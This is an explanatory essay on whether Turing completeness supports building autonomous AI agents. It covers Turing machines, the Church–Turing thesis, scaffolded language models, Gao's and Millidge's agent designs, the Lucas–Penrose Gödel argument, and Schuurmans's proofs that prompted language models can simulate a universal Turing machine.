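# What Turing Completeness Implies About AI Autonomy

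## What Turing completeness, scaffolds and autonomy mean

A computing system is Turing complete if, given enough memory and time, it can run any computer program. The term is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described the abstract machine that such systems are still compared against. Nearly all programming languages are Turing complete. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is also Turing complete when an ordinary program around it supplies a loop, a memory and suitable tools.

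Some people argue from this that engineers can build AI systems that act on their own toward open-ended goals. They may mean that nothing in the theory of computation rules such systems out, that people could build them with existing means, or that some existing systems already fit the description. A proof about computation might settle only the first of these claims.

### A machine that adds one

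A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states, which are labels for how far it has got with the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes each rule as five items: the current state, the symbol under the head, the symbol to write in its place, the direction to move (one square left or right), and the next state.

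Turing modeled his machine on a person doing sums on paper. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) justified the machine's finite number of states by the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited". The person writes down whatever they cannot hold in memory, and the model assumes they never run out of paper.

Here is a complete machine that adds 1 to a binary number. It starts in the state "seek" with its head on the leftmost digit.

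| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | left | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | left | halt |

In "seek", the machine moves to the right-hand end of the number. In "carry", it adds 1 as you would by hand, turning each 1 into 0 and moving left until it reaches a 0, which it turns into 1. The run below starts with 1011 (eleven) on the tape. Parentheses mark the scanned square, and an underscore marks a blank.

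```
step   state   tape
0      seek    (1) 0  1  1  _
1      seek     1 (0) 1  1  _
2      seek     1  0 (1) 1  _
3      seek     1  0  1 (1) _
4      seek     1  0  1  1 (_)
5      carry    1  0  1 (1) _
6      carry    1  0 (1) 0  _
7      carry    1 (0) 0  0  _
8      halt    (1) 1  0  0  _
```

The result is 1100, or twelve. This run never used the last rule, which is for numbers such as 111, where the carry moves past the leftmost digit and the machine has to write a new digit there. The same six rules work for a number of any length, though a million digits would need a longer tape and at most about two million steps.

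### One machine for every program

The add-one machine does one job, and another job needs another table. Turing got round this by turning the table into text. In his notation, state number *i* becomes the letter D followed by *i* copies of A, and symbol number *j* becomes D followed by *j* copies of C, with the blank as symbol 0, the digit 0 as symbol 1 and the digit 1 as symbol 2. Call "seek" state 1 and "carry" state 2. Then the fourth rule in the table above (in "carry", on reading 1, write 0, move left, stay in "carry") comes out as

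DAA DCC DC L DAA

without the spaces. String all six rules together with semicolons between them, and the whole machine is a line of letters that another machine can have on its tape.

Turing then designed a machine that reads such lines. One region of its tape holds the rules of the machine to imitate, and the other holds a running record of that machine's tape, head position and state. On each cycle the universal machine takes the latest entry in the record, checks its state and symbol against each rule in turn until one matches, and copies out a new entry with the change that rule prescribes. To do this, it only has to find marks, compare strings, copy and erase. Its own table contains nothing specific to adding one. The rules on its tape can be, in Turing's phrase, "taken out and exchanged for others".

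So one device can run every program, because a new job requires only new text on the tape. In the same way, a laptop's processor can run a spreadsheet or a game, depending on what is in memory.

### The definition

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, an argument about the computing power of language models, give the formal version. Take functions *f* that turn one finite string of symbols into another. Such a function may be undefined for some inputs, since a Turing machine can run forever without giving an answer. The function *f* is *computable* if there is a Turing machine *M* such that, for all strings *x* and *y*,

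*f*(*x*) = *y* exactly when *M* halts on input *x* with output *y*.

A class of devices is *Turing complete*, or *computationally universal*, if for every computable function *f*, some member of the class computes *f*. A single universal machine counts because it can be treated as a class with one member for each program loaded into it.

This definition requires the member that computes *f* to do so for inputs of every length. A printed table of sums up to 999 does not compute addition in this sense. A shelf of tables, one for each length of number, doesn't either, because no single table covers all of addition. Cui and colleagues conclude that a device with a cap on the length of its input cannot qualify.

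### What the Church–Turing thesis claims

The usual reason for treating a tape and a table of rules as the standard for all computing is the Church–Turing thesis, named for Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. It holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a step-by-step procedure can calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines such a procedure as a finite list of exact instructions that produces the result in a finite number of steps, that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, and that requires no insight or ingenuity.

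The main evidence for the thesis is that very different definitions of calculability turned out to be equivalent. Church defined it through repeated substitution in formulas, without reference to machines, and his definition covers exactly the functions that Turing's machines compute. Most computer scientists accept the thesis, but whether it can be proved is disputed, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. Some logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that a proof is possible, while Turing thought that every argument for the thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition.

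People often take the thesis to cover more than it does. It sets no limit on the time or other resources a procedure may use. The truth-table test in logic, which checks a formula by trying every combination of true and false, counts as a step-by-step procedure even though a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations. The claim that Turing machines are as fast as any other computing device, to within a polynomial factor, is a separate hypothesis about physics, and quantum computers may refute it. The claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, including brains, is another separate hypothesis about physics. Church and Turing's arguments support neither claim, because they concerned human calculation by rote.

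The thesis also doesn't help anyone find programs. It implies that if a procedure exists, so does a Turing machine that carries it out, but not that anyone has written that machine down. For example, a function could return 1 for every input if there is life elsewhere in the galaxy and 0 for every input if there is not. This function is computable because one of two trivial programs computes it, but nobody knows which one.

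No physical computer has an unlimited tape. A computer with *b* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*b* different states. If it runs for more steps than that with no input from outside, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of states. Strictly speaking, then, no laptop is Turing complete. People call laptops Turing complete anyway, on the understanding that someone can add memory when it runs out and the same program will continue. People disagree about whether the difference between finite and extendable memory matters for language models in use.

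### Language models and scaffolds

A language model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Cui and colleagues reduce it to a single line:

*T* : Σ^*N* → Δ(Σ)

Here Σ is the vocabulary of possible tokens, *N* is the *context window* (the largest number of tokens the model can read at once), and Δ(Σ) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Given up to *N* tokens, the model returns a probability for each token that might come next. After "the capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris". (Padding fills the window when the text is shorter than *N*.)

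Training sets the network's internal numbers, which don't change in ordinary use, so the same text in the window always gives the same probabilities. In principle, a lookup table could replace the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, the table would have 10^5,000 rows, which is too many to build but still finite. Because the window holds at most *N* tokens, the model alone does not meet the definition of Turing completeness.

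To produce a passage of text, a second component, the decoding rule, uses the model's probabilities to pick one token. The system adds that token to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats. Once the text fills the context window, something outside the model has to decide which tokens the model receives next.

That something is part of the *scaffold*, the ordinary program around the model. A bare-bones scaffold looks like this:

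```
goal   = instruction from a person
memory = [goal]
repeat:
    context = choose_text(memory, at most N tokens)
    action  = model(context)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result  = carry_out(action)
    memory  = memory + [action, result]
```

The `choose_text` line is *context management*. It might keep the most recent text, a summary of older text, or the results of a memory search. The `model` line stands for as many next-token steps as it takes to write a whole instruction. `carry_out` passes the instruction to a tool, which might search the web, run code, edit a file or send a message, and the last line stores the result. The model reads at most *N* tokens on each pass, but `memory` is kept in ordinary storage and can grow well beyond that.

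The resemblance to a Turing machine is fairly close but not exact. The model serves as the rule table, `memory` serves as the tape, and the loop runs one step after another. But a rule table specifies a single next move, while a model assigns probabilities to several possible moves. Even if the decoding rule always picks the most likely move, that move may be wrong.

For the argument about autonomy, a language model counts as an *agent* if it has a scaffold that lets it choose actions, see their results and continue. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, even among the leading developers. OpenAI emphasizes the outcome, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes who controls the process, requiring that models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The loop above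 could meet both definitions if the model is good enough to finish the task.

### Autonomy

In this report, *autonomy* means pursuing a goal over many steps in a changing environment without a person directing each step. The goal may come from a person, and the definition doesn't require free will, consciousness or anything like human beliefs and desires. It is close to the account in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which is distilled from seven definitions of AI agents in the computer science literature. The paper defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and in particular without step-by-step guidance. Autonomy comes in degrees, and several published scales try to grade it.

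An agent's autonomy depends partly on its settings. If an engineer adds a line to the scaffold, just before `carry_out`, that waits for a person to approve each action, the agent becomes less autonomous even though its model, tools and memory haven't changed. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents call, makes the more general point that a system's configuration determines its autonomy, while its tools determine which actions it can take.

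But settings determine only part of a system's autonomy. The study counts the ability to pursue a high-level objective over a long period as a separate property, "goal complexity", which depends on the context window, the memory system and the underlying model. The working definition above includes some of this, because it requires a system to keep pursuing a goal over many steps while the environment changes. Deleting the approval line lets the loop run unattended, but whether it is still working on the original goal after the thousandth step depends on the model and its memory, not on a setting.

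Two other properties often accompany autonomy and are easy to confuse with it. The first is *generality*, the range of tasks a system can take on. Two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples show that a system can have much more of one than the other. A Waymo self-driving car drives a whole trip without anyone telling it when to turn, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, would discuss almost any subject, but it gave one reply and then waited for the next message.

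Researchers can also vary these properties separately. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people assign causal responsibility to AI, varied the AI's autonomy across written scenarios without changing its generality or goal complexity. Written scenarios like these show that the concepts are distinct, but they aren't evidence that the properties vary independently in real systems, where a better model may well increase all of them together.

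*Competence* is how often a system succeeds at a given kind of task. It differs from what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call "efficacy", which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) describes as an agent's ability to interact directly with its environment. An agent with full control of a bank account has high efficacy even if it loses money every day. An agent can also be autonomous without being competent, for example if it works through the night unsupervised and delivers a program that does not run.

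## The argument from general-purpose computation to autonomous AI

Set out in steps, the argument that a scaffolded language model can act autonomously has four premises:

1. Choosing actions toward a goal is a computable process.
2. A Turing complete system can run any computable process.
3. A language model with a loop and a memory is Turing complete.
4. Tools turn the system's outputs into actions.

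Therefore, people can build such a system to act autonomously.

Premise 2 only restates the definition of Turing completeness. Premise 3 rests on mathematical proofs about particular setups, and anyone who has let a model run commands on a computer has seen an example of premise 4. Premise 1 is the one philosophers have attacked, and it is easy to mistake for a stronger claim than it is.

A system that pursues a goal needs some rule that takes the record of everything so far, including the goal, and returns the next action. Write *H* for the set of possible records and *A* for the set of possible actions. The rule is then a function

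π : *H* → *A*

which computer scientists call a *policy*. A record is a string of symbols, so the earlier definition of "computable" applies to π directly. Premise 1 requires only that at least one computable policy is good enough at pursuing the goal. People might choose their own actions in some way that no computer could copy, and premise 1 could still be true.

For a job with an end date, premise 1 is hard to deny. If the record can't grow past some fixed length, there are only finitely many possible records, and a finite table listing a good action for each one is a program, though the table would be far too big to build. This argument doesn't work for open-ended goals, because the record has no maximum length.

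### Three readings of "can"

Suppose someone concludes that a scaffolded model "can" run a small online shop. They might mean any of three things.

The four premises establish only that the scaffolded model running the shop is not ruled out. Some program would run the shop, and the model could execute that program if it had enough memory and time.

*It is feasible with known means.* People know how to find such a program, or how to train a model that behaves like one, and they can afford to run it fast enough that customers get their replies the same day. The premises don't cover cost, speed or how to find the program, so this reading needs separate evidence.

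*Existing systems already do it.* To settle this, you would give one of them a shop and watch. No theorem would help.

If a system already runs shops, then running shops is feasible, and anything feasible is possible in principle. But a task that is possible in principle may not be feasible, and a feasible task may be one that no system does yet. For example, a 1950 computer with enough extra storage and time could have run a program that beats the world chess champion, but nobody at the time had such a program or knew how to write one.

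In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked whether a machine could do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers then available would.

### Turing on universality and Lovelace's objection

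Premises 1 and 2 go back to that paper. Turing considered what he called discrete-state machines, which jump from one distinct state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions, a lever that can stop it, and a lamp that lights in one of the positions. A short table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of present position and lever setting. A digital computer can use the table to predict what the wheel will do, so it can mimic the wheel. It can mimic any other discrete-state machine in the same way if it has enough storage and speed and a program for that machine. Turing therefore reduced the question about all imaginable machines to a question about any one digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program.

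Turing used the point against a remark by Ada Lovelace about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the notes to her 1843 translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Engine, she wrote that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. People still make the same complaint about AI. Turing replied that Lovelace was right about the evidence she had. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any discrete-state machine. If any such machine can think for itself and originate something, the Engine could too, so her remark can't mark a limit of the Engine in particular.

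The reply rests on an assumption, and the argument about autonomy has the same weakness. Universality implies that if one machine has an ability, a universal machine can have it too. It doesn't show that any machine has the ability, so the argument needs premise 1. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

Turing did address one reason for doubting premise 1, which is that the nervous system changes continuously rather than in discrete steps. A digital computer can't predict exactly what a continuous machine will do, but Turing thought it could give the right sort of answer. If a continuous calculating machine gives slightly varying values for π, a digital computer can imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. An interrogator would struggle to tell the two apart. Similarly, an agent's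 policy doesn't have to reproduce a person's choices exactly for the agent to run a shop.

On feasibility, Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working for fifty years could produce about a billion digits, roughly the storage he thought the game required. Since "some more expeditious method seems desirable", he proposed writing a simple "child" program and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This provides a second answer to Lovelace, because someone who teaches a machine hasn't ordered everything it later does. It is also closer to how companies make language models, whose behavior comes from training rather than written rules.

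The paper has a rough version of premise 4. Turing imagined a machine that stores statements, some of them commands, and is built to carry out a command such as "Do your homework now" automatically once it classes the command as well established. Similarly, the `carry_out` line of a scaffold automatically executes a command that a model writes.

### Gao's design for an agent

Turing left open what the program would look like. Seventy years later Leo Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, sketched one with a language model at its center. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.) The best model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, and Gao began by conceding that GPT-3 had no memory of past interactions and could not follow goals. But it had absorbed a good deal about the world from text, and one could get at this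 by asking it what would happen next. His example of a goal is to get as many paperclips as possible. The agent would work like this:

1. Describe the present situation to the model and ask for a list of things the agent could do.
2. Ask the model to imagine how a sequence of actions would turn out. For example, if the agent spends $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay, how many will it have?
3. Repeat this for many imagined sequences, average the results for each possible opening action, and take the action with the best average. (This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs.)
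4. Ask the model to break the chosen action into smaller sub-goals, and then to translate these into code, shell commands or key presses for an ordinary program to execute.
5. Turn whatever comes back into text, have the model summarize the important parts into a running description of the situation, and prune that description from time to time to make room.

These steps add a planner to the loop from the previous section. Step 4 ends in `carry_out`, and step 5 maintains `memory`. The bare loop has no search like the one in steps 2 and 3, since it takes whatever action the model outputs.

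Gao's case doesn't use Turing completeness. If the design works, it does so because the model predicts consequences well, which Gao expects because of how models are trained. A model in training improves by predicting text more accurately. Once its grammar and spelling are nearly perfect, it can improve further only by getting better at logic, human behavior and how the world works. Gao identifies the lowest possible error with the Shannon entropy of language, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. A model that reached this minimum would write text that nobody could distinguish from a person's.

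This is an argument for feasibility, so it can fail in ways that the argument from universality can't. Gao said his biggest assumption, and the one most likely to be wrong, was that larger models would understand the world much better. He thought models would probably get close to the floor, but said nobody knew how close they had to get for an agent to be useful. He called the design "more a thought experiment" than something about to happen, because GPT-3 wasn't good enough at predicting events. If larger models had stopped improving in 2020, Gao's agent would have been useless, but that would not have ruled out a program that runs a shop.

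### Millidge's natural language computer

By 2023 programmers were putting GPT-4, a much stronger model, into loops with tools, most famously in a project called AutoGPT. That year the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that these systems had the same layout as an ordinary computer. He matched them part by part:

| In a computer | In a scaffolded system | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Language model | Carries out each operation |
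| Working memory (RAM) | Context window | Holds what the next operation can use |
| Disk | Database of stored text | Holds far more, but is slower to use |
| Memory controller | Rule for searching the database | Decides what to fetch |
| Drivers | Plugins | Connect the system to things outside it |
| Program | The scaffold's code | Puts the operations in order |

Millidge called a scaffolded language model a natural language computer because the model turns text into text, much as a processor turns bits into bits. He held that it was fully general in theory, because plain language can express a Turing machine's operations. For example, a model could follow the add-one machine's instruction "If you are carrying and you see a 1, change it to a 0 and move left" while a scaffold kept the tape. This is an informal version of premise 3, and it depends on the model following the instruction correctly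 every time.

Millidge also estimated GPT-4's speed, counting about 100 tokens of output as one natural language operation. By this measure, GPT-4 performed roughly one operation a second, compared with billions a second for an ordinary processor. He acknowledged that the comparison is loose, because a natural language operation can do much more than a processor operation, such as condensing a page to a paragraph.

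He also uses summarizing to show where the comparison fails. When a processor adds two numbers, there is one right answer, but a text has many acceptable summaries, and nobody can specify the best one. The quality varies with the model and the wording of the request. Two runs of the same request can produce different outputs even when the decoding rule always picks the most likely token, because the software that speeds up calculations on graphics chips doesn't always produce exactly the same numbers.

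Millidge considered the unreliability of language models a serious obstacle. Programmers can build many layers of software on a processor because they can rely on each operation underneath. He expected that people would have to make language models much more reliable, and invent a way to correct errors of meaning, before they could build as many layers on them. Engineers also know that they can build any digital circuit from one simple component, the NAND gate, but nobody had found a small set of language operations from which to build all the others.

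A processor has a fixed list of instructions, while a language model will attempt almost any task that someone can describe. A person who wants a polite reply to an angry customer doesn't have to break that job down into arithmetic. This advantage is usually why people build agents around language models and not around, say, spreadsheets. It plays no part in the argument from universality, because a system needs only a handful of simple operations to be Turing complete.

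### "It only predicts the next token"

A language model only predicts the next token, and a common objection to the argument is that it therefore cannot act.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the objection applies a fact about one component to the whole system. Suppose the context contains an instruction to free up disk space and a list of old files. The model assigns high probabilities, one token after another, to a command that deletes one of the files. The decoding rule picks those tokens, and `carry_out` runs the command. The system has then deleted a file, although the model only predicted tokens. Similarly, the rule table of a Turing machine only specifies one move at a time, but a machine with a suitable table can compute anything computable.

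Gao's essay answers each part of the objection. GPT-3 lacked a memory, a goal and a way to affect anything, and Gao's design supplies them outside the model, through the stored description, the search and the translated commands. Someone who wants to keep the objection has to change it, for instance by arguing that training on text can't teach a model to choose good actions when things go wrong. That would be a real objection, but it concerns how well the system acts, not whether it can act. It would also need evidence from working systems, whereas the original objection was supposed to settle the matter without any.

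### Penrose's attack on premise 1

The physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known attempt to refute premise 1 with mathematics. In two books, published in 1989 and 1994, he argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had made a similar case in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* in 1961. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies this as an objection about input and output. It implies that minds can produce results that no Turing machine can. Many other objections to AI concern only what goes on inside a machine, such as whether it feels anything.

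The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, which a computer could apply mechanically. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system *S* that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "*S* cannot prove this sentence". If *S* proved the sentence, it would have proved a falsehood. So if *S* proves only truths, it can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is true. Lucas reasoned that a machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to some system *S*, and so can't produce the Gödel sentence of *S*. He argued that a human can see that the sentence is true, and therefore isn't that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms only creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

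Turing had already answered this argument in 1950. He said that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits, and that a person who outwits one machine in this way hasn't outwitted all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects several later replies. Hilary Putnam pointed out that the Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and people may be unable to establish their own consistency. Paul Benacerraf added that a system equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help.

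Penrose's 1994 book has a cleverer version, which avoids the need to inspect the system at all. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, gives it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system *F* captures all of my reasoning. In short, "I am *F*".
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So, on this supposition, *F* is sound. So is *F*′, which is *F* with the extra assumption "I am *F*".
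3. Therefore I can see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I am *F* and am assuming so, which means that I can see exactly what *F*′ can prove. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Chalmers located this version's mistake in step 2, in the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". He showed that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. His argument applies to a reasoner that can do basic arithmetic, can follow simple inferences, and knows what it believes. Gödel's method gives a sentence *G* that amounts to "I do not believe *G*". If the reasoner believed *G*, it would also believe that it believed *G*, which contradicts *G*, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe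 *G*. But that conclusion is *G* itself, so the reasoner now believes *G*, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

This derivation doesn't depend on the reasoner being a computer. So the contradiction in Penrose's argument may come from an assumption other than "I am *F*". Chalmers concluded that people may well be sound, but can't know it with complete certainty.

Penrose (1996) replied that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if it makes assertions only about sentences stating that a particular computation never halts. *G* is not a sentence of that kind, so the reasoner never has to assert it. His example is an imaginary reasoner that, by definition, is right about every sentence of that kind. The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself, but no computer could be that reasoner, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians resemble it. Penrose accepts that real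 mathematicians make mistakes, but he holds that they can correct them and that his argument is about what people could perceive in principle.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. He thought his theorem implied that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a formal system to examine Penrose's new argument and found that Gödel's either-or statement is provable in it. That statement does not refute premise 1, because the second alternative could be the true one. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than consistency requires, and that the standard axioms of arithmetic can verify their own consistency in a weaker form. If so, machines don't have the blind spot that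 Lucas and Penrose attributed to them.

Even if Penrose were right about all of this, it would barely weaken the argument about autonomy. He concludes that no program captures everything people can in principle see about which computations never halt, but running a shop doesn't require that. Penrose might answer that the gap between people and programs must be wider, because he thinks natural selection favored a general, non-computational ability to understand, which people presumably use in shops too. But Gödel's theorem doesn't support that further claim, and premise 1 doesn't require a program to do the job the way people do.

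A gap of this kind should show first in mathematics. Yet in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result doesn't refute Penrose, since a formal system can produce proofs from accepted axioms, but it shows how much of the work a computer can do without whatever he thinks it lacks. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof has to give people insight and that the AI proofs have given them none. An agent that had to explain its work might fail by that standard, but premise 1 requires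 only that it choose good actions.

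## How language models have been made to run any program

Premise 3 is that a language model with a loop and a memory is Turing complete. Millidge argued for this informally, assuming that the model would follow every instruction correctly. Between 2023 and 2026, Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and several colleagues tested that assumption on models that companies had already trained. They put the rules of a small universal Turing machine into prompts and checked that the model followed every one. Earlier theorems about transformers, the type of network inside most language models, applied to networks whose internal numbers had been chosen to suit the proof.

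### A computer made of prompts

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022. He left the model as it was and gave it the role of a computer's processor. For memory he used a Python dictionary, which stores pieces of text under names. The text under the name `op` always serves as the next prompt. The system runs this loop:

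```
repeat:
    prompt = memory["op"]
    if prompt is "halt": stop
    prompt = fill_in(prompt, memory)
    output = model(prompt)
    for each assignment in output, such as x="5":
        memory["x"] = "5"
```

`fill_in` replaces placeholders in the prompt with values from memory. The model's output can assign new text to `op`, so each answer can determine which prompt comes next.

The code finds the assignments with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "a name, an equals sign, then something in quotation marks". Matching such a pattern takes only a fixed amount of memory, and Schuurmans restricted the surrounding code to operations of that kind. Python is Turing complete by itself, so if the surrounding code were unrestricted, the result would not be evidence about the model.

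To imitate a Turing machine, the memory holds each square of the tape under its number and the position of the head under the name `i`. There is one prompt for each state. This is the prompt for a state called A, in simplified notation, at a moment when the square under the head contains 0:

```
result = "op=B  square[i]=0  i+=1"
if 0==1 then result = "op=A  square[i]=1  i+=1"
result
```

The 0 after "if" is the symbol under the head, which `fill_in` has just inserted into the prompt. The model has to continue the text with the final value of `result`. Since 0 does not equal 1, `result` keeps the value from the first line, and the correct output is `op=B square[i]=0 i+=1`. The loop then selects B's prompt for the next step, writes 0 on the current square and adds 1 to the head's position. So the machine in state A has read 0, written 0, moved right and gone to state B. If the square had contained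 1, the condition would have been true and the machine would have stayed in A.

The model needed help with this, so each prompt opens with about a dozen solved examples of the same form. For several states, including A, the examples include the exact case the model then has to solve, so it could have copied the answer. The proof requires only the right output, however the model arrives at it.

Even with the examples, Schuurmans found the model's behavior brittle. Some of the other models he tried failed. He also couldn't get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if ... then ... else", so the prompt above sets a default first and then changes it.

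### The universal machine U15,2

*Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (Neary and Woods, 2009) presents U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states, labeled A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. The 0 also serves as the blank, and the machine halts when it reads 1 in state J.

People have looked for small universal machines since 1956, when Claude Shannon asked how few states and symbols one could have. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) recount that Minsky and Watanabe competed to find the smallest one in the early 1960s, and that Minsky found one with 7 states and 4 symbols in 1962. When their survey appeared, the smallest known standard universal machine with two symbols was U15,2, which has 15 states. Mathematicians had also proved that a two-symbol machine needs more than three states to be universal, at least if it reserves one rule for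 halting.

To run a program on U15,2, you write it on the tape, as with Turing's own universal machine, but in a different code. You first translate the program into a *bi-tag system*, a list of rules that remove one or two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. The rules go on the left part of the tape and the string goes on the right. Each ordinary symbol in the string becomes a two-square pattern, repeated 3 times for the first symbol of the alphabet, 11 times for the second, and 19 times for the third.

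U15,2 uses these repeats to look up rules by counting. For each repeat in the symbol at the front of the string, it crosses off the repeat, then goes left and crosses off one marker in the list of rules. When it runs out of repeats, it has reached the right rule. It copies that rule's output to the end of the string, restores the markers and starts on the next symbol.

U15,2 is slow because a computation that takes *t* steps on an ordinary Turing machine can take on the order of *t*^6 steps on it, so doubling the computation's length can multiply the time by 64. Schuurmans cared less about speed than about how many rules he had to check and how hard each one was for the model. Another of Neary and Woods's universal machines, with 6 states and 4 symbols, has only 24 combinations of state and symbol, but each state's prompt would need three "if" conditions in a row. Schuurmans couldn't get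 the model to handle those without a much clumsier construction.

### Why 29 checks are enough

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations. State F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 different prompts. Schuurmans gave each one to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, set to always pick the most likely token, and every output was correct.

The 29 checks are enough for any number of steps on a tape of any length because each prompt depends only on the current state and the symbol under the head. The prompt does not include the rest of the tape, the position of the head or the number of steps so far, so the model gets one of the same 29 prompts at every step, even after billions of steps.

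The rest of the proof is by induction. At the start, the memory matches U15,2's tape, head position and state. If they match before a cycle, a correct output changes the memory exactly as U15,2's rule changes the tape and the state, so they still match afterward, and this holds for any number of cycles. U15,2 can run any program, so the model with its memory and loop can too.

### Lag systems

In 2023, the Python code still looked up the symbol under the head, picked the assignments out of the model's output and added 1 to the head's position. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini thought this weakened the result, and in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) they looked for a way to do without the dictionary and the parser. A language model's output is already a growing text, so it can serve as the memory if the system keeps adding to the end while the model reads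 from the front.

Wang (1963) introduced a machine that works this way, the *lag system*, in *Tag Systems and Lag Systems*. It has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols of the string, finds the rule for that combination, adds the rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. The version that Schuurmans and colleagues used reads two symbols at each step. A lag system has no head and no separate state, so the string has to hold everything that changes as it runs.

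They build up to a full Turing machine from a very simple lag system that moves a mark along a string. The example below uses five letters, one of them marked with a star, and three rules:

- If neither of the first two letters has a star, add the first letter to the end as it is.
- If the second letter has a star, add the first letter to the end with a star.
- If the first letter has a star, add it to the end without the star.

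```
step   string              reads    adds
0      a  b  c  d* e       a  b     a
1      b  c  d* e  a       b  c     b
2      c  d* e  a  b       c  d*    c*
3      d* e  a  b  c*      d* e     d
4      e  a  b  c* d       e  a     e
5      a  b  c* d  e
```

After five steps the letters are back in their original order, and the star has moved one place to the left, from d to c. If the star marks the position of a Turing machine's head, the head has moved left.

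Moving the star to the right is much harder. Each letter is moved to the end of the string, and the letter to its right determines whether it gets a star, so the star can only travel left. To get one place to the right, it has to travel left almost all the way around the string, as if the string were a ring. Schuurmans and colleagues added more markers, some circling quickly and some slowly, so that the system can detect when the star has arrived.

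The cost is large. When the string has *n* symbols, one move of the simulated head to the left takes 2*n* steps of the lag system, while a move to the right within the existing string takes

*n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*

steps. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 200 steps to go left and 980,400 to go right. Each step is a separate call to the language model.

In the full construction, each symbol of the lag system combines the contents of one tape square, the Turing machine's state if the head is on that square, and a marker used for moving the head. Schuurmans and colleagues gave a procedure that turns any Turing machine into such a lag system. For U15,2, the procedure produced 2,027 rules and 262 symbols.

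### 2,027 rules on Gemini

The test used gemini-1.5-pro-001, which Google released in 2024. Schuurmans and colleagues gave each of the 262 symbols a two-token code. Every prompt contained the complete list of rules, followed by the codes for the two symbols at the front of the string. The model had to find the matching rule, write the code for its output and stop. After some experimentation, the researchers found one prompt with which the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. An induction like the one from 2023 extends these checks to runs of any length.

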